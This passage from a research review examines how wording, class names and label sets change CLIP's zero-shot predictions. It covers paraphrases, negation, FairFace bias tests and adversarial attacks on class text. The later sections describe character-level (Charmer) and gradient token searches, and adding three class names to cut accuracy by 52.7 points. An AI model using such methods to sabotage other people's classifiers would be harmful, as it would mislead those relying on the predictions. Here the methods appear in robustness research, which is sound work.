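The best template for a class can also be strange. For "polecat", the origami template reached 84% accuracy and the next best only 52%, although ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. Volkov and colleagues note that only 32% of the polecat images have correct labels. The origami template may therefore have been better at matching mistakes in the labels than at recognising polecats. The wording still changed the predictions, but in such cases a higher score doesn't mean a better classifier.

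Researchers do count flips directly for chat models that answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, as in the *PSF-Med* results. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also defines a measure of how far a paraphrase moves the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which detects shifts too small to change the answer. The same measurement would be easy to make for CLIP using margins.

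### Actions and postures

Longer descriptions can do more damage than a changed article. Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, selected 285 COCO photographs of people who were sitting, standing, or walking or running. They wrote one prompt per class at each of three levels of detail:

- Minimal: "a photo of a person" followed by the class name.
- Action cue: for example, "a person seated on a chair" or "a person mid-stride with one foot off the ground".
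- Body geometry: for example, "hips and knees bent at right angles" for sitting.

| Model | Minimal | Action cue | Body geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 | 68.8% | 55.1% | 56.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 71.2% | 52.6% | 62.8% |
| SigLIP | 36.5% | 31.6% | 31.2% |

The model that Tang and Jacob call OpenCLIP is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, according to their methods section. With action cues, it classified 150 images correctly instead of 203, so at least 18.6% of its predictions changed. MetaCLIP 2, a Meta model trained on more carefully selected data, classified 39 fewer images correctly. SigLIP's accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing with every set of prompts. When the only classes were "sitting" and "walking or running", MetaCLIP 2's accuracy still fell from 93.8% to 75.1%.

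They call this "prompt overfitting", meaning that too much detail constrains the model. However, the prompts differ in meaning as well as in detail. "Seated on a chair" is a poor description of someone sitting on the ground, and a photograph of someone walking may not show one foot off the ground. The experiment also used only one prompt per class at each level of detail, so it can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of those particular phrases. It shows that adding detail meant to help can greatly reduce accuracy, but not that detail is harmful in general.

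### Reworded searches

The most systematic tests of paraphrasing used image search. Tran and Rossetto took 190 queries from the TRECVID video-search competitions of 2016 to 2022 and ranked about one million video frames against each. They tested seven models like CLIP, none of them OpenAI's original, and edited the queries in three ways:

- Lexical edits changed capital letters or punctuation, or introduced typing errors.
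- Syntactic edits reduced the query to its keywords or nouns, sometimes in shuffled order.
- Semantic edits replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased the whole query.

They compared the rankings before and after each edit using rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives the most weight to the top of the list. Its standard definition is

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k\geq 1}p^{\,k-1}\,\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

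where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the top $k$ frames for the original and edited queries, and $p$ controls how quickly the weight falls. Identical rankings give 1 and rankings with nothing in common give 0. With $p=0.99$, the value that Tran and Rossetto used, about 85% of the weight falls on the first 100 results. They define instability as 1 − RBO.

The regression estimated the baseline instability at 0.568, so the weighted overlap between the two lists was about 43%. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra division by $k$, which would give even identical rankings an instability above 0.95, so the reported figure must come from another version, presumably the standard one.) The baseline pools mild and severe edits, so it doesn't describe a typical typing error or paraphrase.

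Lexical edits changed the rankings least. Changing capital letters usually had no effect, but adding a full stop to the end of a query changed the results. Syntactic edits considerably lowered the overlap between the results for the original and edited queries, and semantic edits left very little overlap. Shuffling a query's words lowered the overlap less than cutting the query down to its nouns or keywords, which fits CLIP's weak sensitivity to word order.

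Tran and Rossetto also wanted to know which edits cause more change than they should. Their brittleness index divides instability by the distance that the edit moved the query's embedding:

$$\mathcal{B}=\log\left(\frac{\text{instability}\times D}{d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the original and edited queries. $D$ is the average cosine distance between different queries and puts the models on a common scale. Lexical edits had the highest brittleness. Paraphrases changed the ranking more in total than a full stop did because they moved the embedding further, but a full stop changed it more per unit of distance.

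Part of this contrast comes from the index itself, which divides instability by the cosine distance $d$. For vectors of length 1, $d$ is half the square of the ordinary distance between them. Suppose a full stop moves a query by 0.1 and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4, and the instabilities are 0.15 and 0.60. Instability is then 1.5 times the ordinary distance in both cases. But the cosine distances are 0.005 and 0.08, so the index is 30 for the full stop and only 7.5 for the paraphrase. Harmless punctuation should ideally change nothing, so the instability is still a fault, but a high index alone doesn't show that small edits cause disproportionately large changes in the ranking.

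In *PRSM*, Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025) tested smaller, more controlled edits to OpenAI's style of prompt. They used captions such as "A photo of a young female academic" to search a collection of images in which gender and other attributes vary systematically. Their Paraphrase Ranking Stability Metric (PRSM) measures the overlap between the top results and the correlation between the full rankings. The overlap in the top 100 was as follows:

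| Change to the caption | Shared top-100 images |
|---|---|
| "an image of" to "a picture of" | 89.1% |
| "an image of" to no opening phrase | 78.5% |
| A synonym for one attribute | 69.9% or 73.9%, depending on the attribute |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 64.2% |
| Synonyms for both attributes | 63.1% |

Replacing "image" with "picture" in the opening phrase changed about 11 of the top 100 images, and dropping the phrase changed about 21. Schlegel and colleagues describe CLIP as robust to these changes, which is generous because the opening phrase contains no information about the person in the picture. They acknowledge that some synonyms differ slightly in meaning, so some of the change from rewording the attributes may be appropriate. In every comparison, the overlap for captions about men was within four percentage points of the overlap for captions about women.

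The other half of the metric, the correlation between full rankings, is hard to believe, so the top-100 overlap is safer evidence. The correlation was at most 0.04, which would mean that the edit left the order almost unrelated to the original. The top results were far more stable for "image" and "picture" than for complete paraphrases, yet the correlation was lower (0.024 against 0.030). Such low values could come from correlating the lists of image identifiers instead of each image's rank.

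*Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024) gives an example in which CLIP returned different images for two queries that differed only in the word "was". The example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

These search results can't be converted into flip rates, because any change in similarity common to all the classes cancels out in a classifier, whereas in a search every image whose similarity changes can move up or down the list. A tiny change in similarity can also make two frames swap places in a ranking of a million, but it wouldn't change the answer of a classifier with a wide margin.

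### Are larger models steadier?

Larger models aren't consistently less sensitive to wording. Volkov and colleagues compared bare class names from ImageNet's original list with OpenAI's improved names in an average of seven templates. The improved text raised accuracy by 7.2 points for CLIP ViT-L/14 and by 2.8 to 4.3 points for newer and mostly larger models. But the newer models had fewer errors to correct, and as a share of each model's errors, the improvement was 24% for CLIP and 14% to 21% for the others, a much smaller difference. The comparison also changes the names and templates together, and for the larger SigLIP 2 model, the new names alone account for 2.4 of the 3.9 points.

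With the class names fixed, SigLIP 2's accuracy varied by 2.8 points across the four templates that describe ordinary photographs. OpenCLIP's accuracy varied by 0.8 points, even though the model is only a little over half the size of SigLIP 2.

Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes some of the differences in training. Allingham and colleagues ran five sizes of CLIP with the templates OpenAI wrote by hand for each dataset and with a common pool of 247 templates, averaging the templates in both cases. On ImageNet, the accuracy gap between the two sets shrank from 1.24 points for ResNet-50 to 0.59 for ViT-L/14, the largest model. On the eleven other datasets, it fell from 3.32 points for ResNet-50 to 1.69 for ViT-B/16, then rose to 2.80 for ViT-L/14.

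Training can affect how sensitive a model is to wording, even when size stays the same. Tran and Rossetto found that FARE2-H14 gave more stable search results than LAION-H14, which has the same architecture but lacks FARE2-H14's extra training on text with altered characters. EVA02-L14, which uses a large language model as its text encoder, was also more stable overall and handled paraphrases better, but it consistently did poorly when queries were cut down to keywords.

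## What goes wrong when class names or the label set are badly chosen?

A badly chosen class name can reduce accuracy far more than a badly chosen template. Naming 200 bird species in Latin instead of English reduced the accuracy of one CLIP-style model from 76% to 7%. Leaving a class out of the label set also causes errors, because the classifier has to assign every image to one of the listed classes.

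### Names with two meanings

ImageNet has two "crane" classes, one for the bird and one for the construction machine. If a user enters "crane" for both, the two prompts are identical and so are their embeddings. Every image is then equally similar to both classes, and the software breaks the tie arbitrarily, usually by picking whichever class comes first in the list. A new template can't help, because it changes both prompts in the same way. The user has to rename the classes, for example to "crane bird" and "construction crane".

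An ambiguous name can also cause errors when only one of its meanings is in the label set. OpenAI gives the example of "boxer" in the Pets dataset, where it means a breed of dog but could also mean an athlete. If the embedding of "boxer" partly reflects people in boxing gloves, it will match pictures of the dog less well, and another breed may score higher. OpenAI therefore used the template "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." The extra words add little to "beagle", which already means a dog, but they can move the embedding of "boxer" towards the right meaning. Later methods generate broader categories like "pet" automatically.

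OpenAI reported that this template worked well but gave no figure for it. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenCLIP scored 84.0% on Pets with "a photo of {}" and 86.7% with OpenAI's template. OpenAI's template also adds the article "a", and the scores are averages over all 37 breeds, so the comparison doesn't show how many more boxer photos the model classified correctly because of the extra words.

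CLIP often picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word even when the text contains a clue. *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on 463 items, each with an ambiguous word, a second word that settles its meaning, and ten pictures. For "bank erosion", the right picture shows a riverbank and a wrong one shows a piggy bank. CLIP chose the right picture for 58.1% of the items.

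They then averaged several prompts for each item, such as "the concept of bank in erosion" and "a photo of bank erosion", along with prompts built from synonyms and several altered copies of each picture. This raised the result to 62.2%, or 19 more items. Part of the gain may come from the choice of model, since the 62.2% came from a version of CLIP trained on public data, and another version, ViT-B/32, reached only 59.4% with the same method. In a separate test, the extra prompts alone reached 62.5% and the altered pictures alone 57.5%, so the improvement seems to come from the prompts. But replacing the phrase with an automatically selected dictionary definition lowered the result to 46.2%. The task is to choose a picture for a text, the reverse of classification, so these figures aren't error rates for class names.

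### Technical names and rare names

A name with only one meaning can still work badly. In *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared scientific names such as "Lepus timidus" with common English names such as "mountain hare". They also tried using whichever of the two names was more frequent in LAION-400M, the public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs used to train the OpenCLIP models they tested. The table shows the results for the larger of the two models.

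| Dataset | Scientific name | Common name | More frequent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 6.92% | 76.27% | 76.70% |
| Semi-Aves (200 bird species) | 11.10% | 59.00% | 58.45% |
| Semi-iNaturalist (810 species of all kinds) | 9.21% | 20.17% | 20.32% |
| Flowers102 | 77.28% | 73.49% | 78.95% |

Common names did much better than scientific names for animals but slightly worse for flowers. Adding descriptions written by GPT-4 to the scientific names gained at most 3.5 points. *Species196* (2023) also found that common names gave the best zero-shot accuracy on a different collection of species.

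Parashar and colleagues attribute the difference to the training captions, which often lack scientific names. That fits Semi-iNaturalist, where LAION-400M contains only 468 of the 810 scientific names. It doesn't explain the contrast between birds and flowers, because LAION-400M contains almost equal shares of their scientific names, 190 of 200 in CUB-200 and 98 of 102 in Flowers102. The contrast may depend on how often each name appears and what kind of picture it appears with. Everyday English also borrows many Latin plant names, such as "petunia", "magnolia" and "hibiscus", so a scientific flower name may often contain a familiar word.

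In their later paper, Parashar and colleagues extended the idea to all kinds of classes. They asked ChatGPT for synonyms of each class name, counted how often each synonym occurred in the captions, and used the most frequent one. For example, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times more common in LAION. They kept a synonym only if its text embedding was closer to its own class's original name than to any other class's name. The table gives accuracies for a small OpenCLIP model with OpenAI's templates.

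| Dataset | Original name | Frequent synonym, no filter | Frequent synonym, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.9% | 50.5% | 63.6% |
| Flowers102 | 68.0% | 45.0% | 76.6% |
| Cars | 79.2% | 59.3% | 82.7% |
| Aircraft | 16.7% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| CUB-200 | 63.8% | 55.6% | 64.0% |
| Pets | 86.7% | 39.9% | 88.8% |
| Food101 | 80.9% | 63.5% | 81.0% |
| DTD (textures) | 54.5% | 10.9% | 59.9% |

Filtered synonyms helped on every dataset, though by less than a point on three of them, including ImageNet, where OpenAI had already improved the class names by hand. Unfiltered synonyms made results much worse. On DTD, the scores with filtered and unfiltered synonyms differ by 49 points, so at least 49% of the predictions must have changed, averaged over the classes.

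The filter matters because a synonym's safety depends on the other classes. ChatGPT generated "big cat" for "tiger", which would be harmless in a list with "elephant" and "giraffe" but is risky in ImageNet, which also has a class for tabby cats. A synonym can also differ slightly in meaning from the original class name. In *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of Vision-Language Models for Improving Gaze Following* (2024), the choice of synonym greatly changed results for classes such as "reaching", whose listed synonyms included "grabbing" and "catching".

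Parashar and colleagues present frequent synonyms as a remedy especially for rare classes. Across nine datasets, the rarest fifth of the classes gained 4.3 points on average and the others 2.1. But much of this difference comes from EuroSAT, where the rarest fifth is just two classes of satellite image. Without EuroSAT, the average gains are 2.6 and 2.5 points. A better name helps when the old one was obscure, but it can't make up for images missing from the training data. CLIP recognises fewer than 10% of the images in some ImageNet classes, such as "night snake".

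OpenAI also edited class names by hand before publishing CLIP's results. *Prompts for Image Classification* lists the names it used for 26 datasets. In EuroSAT, "brushland or shrubland" replaces the original "Herbaceous Vegetation", and another class is called "residential buildings or homes or apartments". In a dataset of facial expressions, some classes have several names, and one is called both "neutral" and "bored", although a bored face isn't neutral. CLIP's published accuracies therefore reflect this editing as well as the encoders.

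### Names that are too general

CLIP recognises a leopard more reliably as a "leopard" than as a "feline", although both names are correct. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to add 820 broader categories to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a picture of a leopard also counted as a big cat, a feline, a mammal and an animal.

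They then scored each image for each broad category in two ways. The first method used the category's own name in the prompt. The second used the prompts of all the specific classes within the category and took the highest score, so an image's score for "feline" might be its score for "leopard". They compared the methods by mean average precision, which is 100% if, for every category, the images that belong to it all score higher than those that don't.

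| Model | Broad name | Highest score among specific names |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 24.9% | 58.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 33.6% | 72.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 32.7% | 74.9% |

The specific names worked better for 775 of the 820 categories, and the gap was widest in the largest model. The averages include some very abstract categories, such as "signal" and "location", which few people would use to sort photographs, so the gap may be smaller for practical categories such as "vehicle".

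People who write captions tend to name things specifically, which probably explains much of the gap. Xu and colleagues tested this with UniCL, a model that can learn from both captions and class labels. The gap was 27.4 points for a version trained on web captions, but 3.1 points for one with the same architecture trained on a larger relative of ImageNet that includes many broad categories. The second version was also worse at recognising the specific classes, however. Someone separating animals from vehicles may therefore do better to list many kinds of each and merge the predictions.

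Mixing short and detailed class texts is risky too. Xu and colleagues found that a correct but simple text could score lower than a more detailed text with a mistake. For a picture of a dog, "a picture with a dog" might score lower than a caption that also mentions a cow and an orange couch. If one class has only a name and another has a full description, their scores may partly reflect how detailed each text is.

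### Classes defined by what is absent

Someone screening X-rays might use the classes "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". CLIP barely distinguishes a text from its negation, so the two classes get similar scores for every X-ray, and a small change in wording can reverse the prediction.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called NegBench to test how models handle negation. In one task, the model chose the correct caption for an image from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On a standard set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption stated what was present, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent.

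CLIP does worse than guessing because the wrong captions often name something that is in the picture. Suppose a photograph shows a dog but no cat. The correct caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not include a dog". A model that mostly ignores "not" will score the second higher because it mentions the dog. When the labels are "dog" and "no dog", both mention the same animal, so the scores contain little information about whether the dog is there, rather than favoring the wrong label.

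In the test most similar to classifying with a pair of class names, Alhamoud and colleagues asked two medical models to label chest X-rays by choosing between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung). When they replaced the second option with "This image does not show Lung Opacity", performance fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. CONCH is designed for microscope images of tissue, so its result is weaker evidence about models designed for X-rays. Larger general-purpose models were no better at negation than small ones.

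*Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. When Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on tens of millions of synthetic captions, many of them negated, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about COCO photographs rose from 39.2% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning on ordinary captions lowered it to 34.7%, so the gain came from the new captions. But 54.4% is still far too low to rely on. An earlier model, ConCLIP, was trained on negated captions that all followed one sentence pattern. It could tell "dog" from "no dog", but it gave "no dog" and "no cat" nearly the same embedding. *Not Just What's There* argues that fine-tuning can damage CLIP's other abilities, so it leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a separate component for negation.

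A user can avoid negation by describing what a negative case looks like, for example "a chest X-ray of healthy lungs". The user still needs labelled X-rays to check whether the new pair of prompts works.

### Missing classes

Because the scores always add up to 1, an image with no suitable class still gets a prediction. Adding a class changes the scores in a simple way. If the new class gets a score of $q$ for an image, the score of each old class changes from $p_i$ to

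$$p_i' = p_i\,(1-q)$$

Adding a class to the label set, whether by accident or deliberately, shrinks all the old scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Each image therefore either keeps its old class or moves to the new one.

Adding a label that is close to the correct one but wrong can greatly reduce accuracy. In OpenAI's tests on surveillance footage, CLIP matched 515 images to hand-written descriptions of the scene, with at least six options each time, and was right 91.8% of the time. When OpenAI added a close but wrong description, such as "parking lot with red car" when the car was white, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the new description for 40.7% of the images. These two figures add up to the original 91.8%, as expected if CLIP chose the new description only for images it had previously classified correctly.

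OpenAI tested CLIP on 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. The label set had 14 classes that combined seven racial categories with "man" or "woman". OpenAI added four non-human classes ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") to see whether CLIP would assign these demeaning labels to some groups more than others.

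| FairFace category | Crime-related classes | Non-human classes |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP put 4.9% of the faces in a non-human class, and the rate for Black faces was nearly twice that of any other group. It put 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women in a crime-related class.

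These rates also depend on how strongly the faces match the appropriate classes. In a separate test, CLIP identified the race of 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of other faces. Captions seldom mention that someone is white, so White faces may match the "white" classes only weakly, making CLIP more likely to choose "criminal" instead. That would help explain the high crime-related rate for White faces, but not the almost equal rate for Indian faces. A low rate in the table doesn't prove that CLIP has no harmful association for that group, since a strong match with the right class could hide it.

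Young people received the demeaning labels most often, so OpenAI added a "child" class and repeated the test. The table shows the share of faces assigned to a crime-related or non-human class.

| Age | Original label set | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
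| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The images, encoders and demeaning classes were the same as before. Adding a class can't move images between the existing ones, so the 30.7% of faces aged 3 to 9 that left the demeaning classes must all have moved to "child". For adults, the rates fell by at most 1.3 points.

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) reports a similar test in which CLIP assigned crime-related labels to 8% or 13% of FairFace portraits, depending on the model's size, and non-human labels to almost none. These results neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's rates, because the newer test used different candidate classes and combined scores differently.

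Al Sahili and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by removing directions linked to gender and race from the text embeddings. In the smaller CLIP model, this reduced the relative gap between how often men and women received crime-related labels from 119% to 11%. But the share of all portraits given one of these demeaning labels rose from 8% to 28%.

### Are these the user's mistakes?

One could object that the users specified their tasks badly, so the errors are weak evidence about the model. A reasonable test is whether a person who knows the subject could sort the images correctly with the same list of classes.

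Nobody could tell the two classes named "crane" apart by name alone. Some of the texture names in DTD also overlap. Parashar and colleagues point out that "dotted" includes "polka-dotted", and that people use "smeared" and "stained" interchangeably. When a change of wording moves a picture between two such overlapping textures, both answers may be defensible.

The reply fails for scientific names, broad categories and negation. An ornithologist can sort birds by their Latin names, and anyone can see that a leopard is a feline. Being more careful wouldn't have helped the user, because a scientific name is usually more precise than a common one. To choose better names, the user would have to know which words were common in the training captions, but OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data. Parashar and colleagues could count names only because LAION is public.

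The errors in the FairFace test came partly from the label set, which left out "child", and partly from CLIP itself. OpenAI warns that poor choices of classes can lead to poor results, but a person with the same list would have put a seven-year-old boy in one of the classes for men rather than under "thief" or "gorilla". CLIP also put 10% to 19% of the adults in each age group in a demeaning class, even though every adult had a suitable one.

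## What can someone achieve by choosing the text adversarially?

Someone who can add class names to a label set can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In one experiment, adding three names cut CLIP's accuracy on a ten-class benchmark by 52.7 percentage points. Changing a single character can also move a text's embedding far, and such edits made CLIP misclassify many news articles and reviews. It is still unknown how much these edits harm image classification when made to class prompts.

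### Who writes the text and who relies on it

An adversarial prompt is class text that someone chooses to make the classifier make mistakes. People who write prompts for their own images have no reason to do this, so the risk arises when one person writes the text and another relies on the predictions.

| Who | What they can change | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| A user who defines a category in a shared system | One class name, or one extra class | To pull images into their category |
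| A supplier of ready-made prompts | The template, the class names or a learned prompt | To make other people's classifiers fail |
| An evaluator who compares models | Usually the template | To make one model look better or worse |
| Someone who publishes captions on the web | Text that may become training data | To change what the encoders learn |

An evaluator could choose whether SigLIP 2 or OpenCLIP wins on ImageNet by choosing the template, without using an algorithm. SigLIP 2 won with "itap of a {}" but lost with "a photo of the small {}", and the published numbers would be true in either case.

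A supplier with no restrictions could swap the names "cat" and "dog". They could also put the same text, more than 77 tokens long, before every class name. Software that shortens prompts by cutting off the end would then drop the names and give every class the same prompt. Anyone who read the prompts would notice either change, so researchers mostly study changes small enough for a reader to miss or accept.

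### Small edits as an optimisation problem

The usual measure of a small change is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Given an original text $S$ and a budget of $k$ edits, the attacker looks for the text $S'$ that solves

$$\max_{S'\,:\,d(S,S')\le k}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L(x_j,y_j;S')$$

Here $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, $x_j$ is an image, $y_j$ is its true class and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the true class a low score. The attacker targets a single image when $n=1$, while for larger $n$ the same edit has to work for many images at once.

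Editing a single class name has a limited effect. Suppose there are ten classes with equal numbers of images. If an attacker misspells one name so badly that no image matches it, accuracy falls by at most ten percentage points. For accuracy to fall further, the classifier must also assign images from the other nine classes to the misspelt name. Editing the template has no such limit, because it changes every prompt.

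### Searching through characters

Trying every possible edit soon requires a lot of computation. Charmer, an attack published in 2024, saves time by choosing the position first and the character afterwards. An edit can replace or delete an existing character, or insert a new one in a gap before, between or after the characters. "A photo of a bear" has 17 characters, counting spaces, and 18 gaps, which makes $2\times17+1=35$ candidate positions.

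The search puts a test character, such as a space, in each position and measures the loss. It keeps the positions where the loss rose most, then tries every character of the alphabet in each of them. With 20 positions kept and an alphabet of 100 characters, the bear prompt takes 2,035 trials (35 to test the positions and 2,000 to test the characters), compared with 3,500 for trying every character in every position. The difference is much larger for long texts, such as a 240-character news article, which needs about 2,500 trials instead of 48,100. If several edits are allowed, the attacker repeats the search on the edited text.

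This kind of search needs only the model's outputs. It also exploits how CLIP splits text into tokens. A common word such as "bear" is usually a single token, but one wrong letter can break it into fragments that have little to do with bears.

### Searching through tokens

An attacker who has the model's weights, which are public for CLIP, can search for whole tokens to use in the prompt. Wang, Jia and colleagues used such a search to improve CLIP's templates (*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, 2024). They started with "A photo of a" before the class name and replaced those four words one at a time.

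The text encoder first turns each token into an input vector. For a token with input vector $e_{\text{old}}$, the search estimates how a replacement would change the loss:

$$\Delta L\approx(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla L$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the input vector changes. A single gradient is enough to rank every token in the vocabulary. Because the estimate is rough, the search then measures the real loss for the 20 most promising replacements and continues from the best few.

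In one example, the search turned "A photo of a" into "lovely picture show the". Wang and colleagues raised CLIP ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy from 63.40% to 65.16% by averaging templates found by the search instead of hand-written ones.

An attacker can run the same search with the sign reversed, keeping the tokens that raise the loss. Wang and colleagues took the search step from earlier work on adversarial triggers, short phrases that make language models fail. They didn't run the reversed search on CLIP, so they didn't measure how far it would lower accuracy. Their gain of 1.76 points is a poor guide to the size of that drop, because hand-written templates are already close to the best available and accuracy has much further to fall than to rise.

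Token searches often produce odd text that a reader would question, but a language model can write more fluent attacks. In *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (2025), language models edited the captions of images, videos and audio clips, and the results deceived CLIP-like models on several datasets. The paper attacked captions rather than class prompts.

### When is a changed prediction an error?

If an attacker changes "a photo of a bear" to "a photo of a beer", pictures of bears should stop matching the prompt, because the classifier is working correctly with a different label.

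Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Robustness in Both Domains* when they attacked captions given to an image generator. With two edits allowed, the search changed "stop" to "shop", "bananas" to "bandanas" and "bear" to "beer". The generator drew what the new captions described, so its pictures weren't mistakes.

Class names are short, so a single-character edit is especially likely to turn them into other words. In CIFAR-10, such an edit can turn "deer" into "beer", "ship" into "shop", "horse" into "house" and "frog" into "fog". It can also turn "cat" into "car", which means almost the same as another class, "automobile".

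Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore adopted a rule from earlier work on image generators, which forbids edits that create new English words. Their software checks each edited text against a dictionary. The rule blocks "beer", but some real words got through, including "grads" for "grass" and "smurf" for "surf". The rule also doesn't test whether a reader would still understand the label. Someone who sees "bexr" in a list of animals will probably guess "bear", but in a list that also includes drinks it could mean "bear" or "beer". A stricter test would be to show people the full label set and ask them which class each edited name refers to.

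Replacing whole tokens changes the meaning of a sentence more often than changing characters does. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which one token-replacement attack on language models changed the meaning 56.5% of the time, so they restricted their own work to characters.

Synonyms can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody chooses them for that purpose, as unfiltered ChatGPT synonyms for texture names did in Parashar and colleagues' tests. An attacker who could pick the worst of those synonyms would do at least as much damage. But many of them were poor names for their classes, so the tests don't show how much damage an attacker could do with accurate synonyms.

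### Character edits in news, reviews and searches

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how character edits affect CLIP's text encoder, but their task was to classify text. AG-News is a collection of news articles in four categories. One image represents each category, and CLIP assigns each article to the category whose image matches it best. The attacker edits the article. The researchers tested reviews the same way, with one image for positive and one for negative. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

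| Texts | No edit | One character edited | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news) | 74.4% | 44.7% | 25% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 80.9% | 21.0% | 50% |
| SST-2 (film reviews, single sentences) | 71.2% | 6.8% | 50% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 61.6% | 13.7% | 50% |

A text counts as correct in the second column only if the search found no edit that made CLIP misclassify it, so accuracy can fall far below random guessing. A more thorough search could only lower the figures.

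On AG-News, accuracy fell close to zero when four or five edits were allowed. Making the image encoder resistant to pixel changes didn't help. That version of CLIP scored higher on the original articles, at 78.7%, but fell to 44.5% after one edit. Larger models did no better. OpenCLIP's ViT-g/14 fell from 67.3% to 35.8%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained more resistant text encoders, which lost less accuracy.

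These results don't carry over directly to image classifiers. The attacker chose a separate edit for every article, whereas an edited class prompt stays the same for every image. In this test, the attacker could also introduce new English words. This matters more for a prompt in which one word names the class than for an article, whose topic usually survives one changed word.

Their image search test is closer to zero-shot classification, because the attacker edits a short text that CLIP compares with unedited images. They used 1,000 COCO captions as queries and edited each one to make it more similar to an unrelated target text, this time without creating new English words. The table shows how often the right image came first, averaged over three target texts.

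| Model | No edit | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 58.6% | 47.8% | 39.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 60.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% |

These effects come from edits chosen to do harm. Accidental typing errors were in the mildest group of edits in Tran and Rossetto's search tests.

No one seems to have published a direct test, which would edit characters in the class prompts and count how many images the classifier then gets wrong. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested image classification on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, but they attacked only the pixels in those tests.

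There is good reason to expect adversarial edits to do some damage. A single edit chosen to move a COCO caption's embedding as far as possible, without introducing new English words, lowered its cosine similarity to the original to 0.56 on average, and two edits lowered it to 0.33. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 between two COCO captions, so one edit can move a caption almost as far as replacing it with a random one. This comparison is rough because the two measurements may come from different versions of CLIP.

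The margins between classes are tiny by comparison. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how far the correct class's similarity exceeded that of the best wrong class on CIFAR-100, and the median was 0.005. For half of the images, the correct class was therefore either behind or ahead by at most 0.005. Any correct prediction in that half becomes wrong if an edit lowers the correct prompt's similarity to the image by more than 0.005 and the other prompts stay the same. How often a single edit can do this for a whole class of images, while a reader still recognises the class name, has not been measured.

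### Three added names

Of the attacks on class text, only adding a class has been tested directly on image classification. Ren and colleagues searched the nouns in WordNet for the three that lowered accuracy most when added to CIFAR-10's label set as extra classes. Adding the three they found, "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae", lowered accuracy by 52.7 points.

Adding class names can change a prediction only to one of the added names, so at least 52.7% of the images must have switched from the correct class to one of the three new names.

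Ordinary class names do less harm than adversarially chosen ones. Ren and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-B/32 correctly classified 81.2% of pictures of five kinds of insect from CIFAR-100. Adding the other 95 class names lowered this to 57.0%. The loss can be much smaller for groups of five more distinctive classes, such as flowers or trees, and was about half a point for the flower group.

Ren and colleagues suggest that CLIP handles abstract words poorly, since the chosen names are less concrete than "flower". But some of the new labels are arguably correct. Equidae is the family that includes horses, one of the ten classes. CIFAR-10's pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so "bitmap" describes all of them well. "Automobile insurance" is wrong for a picture of a car, although web pages about car insurance often show one.

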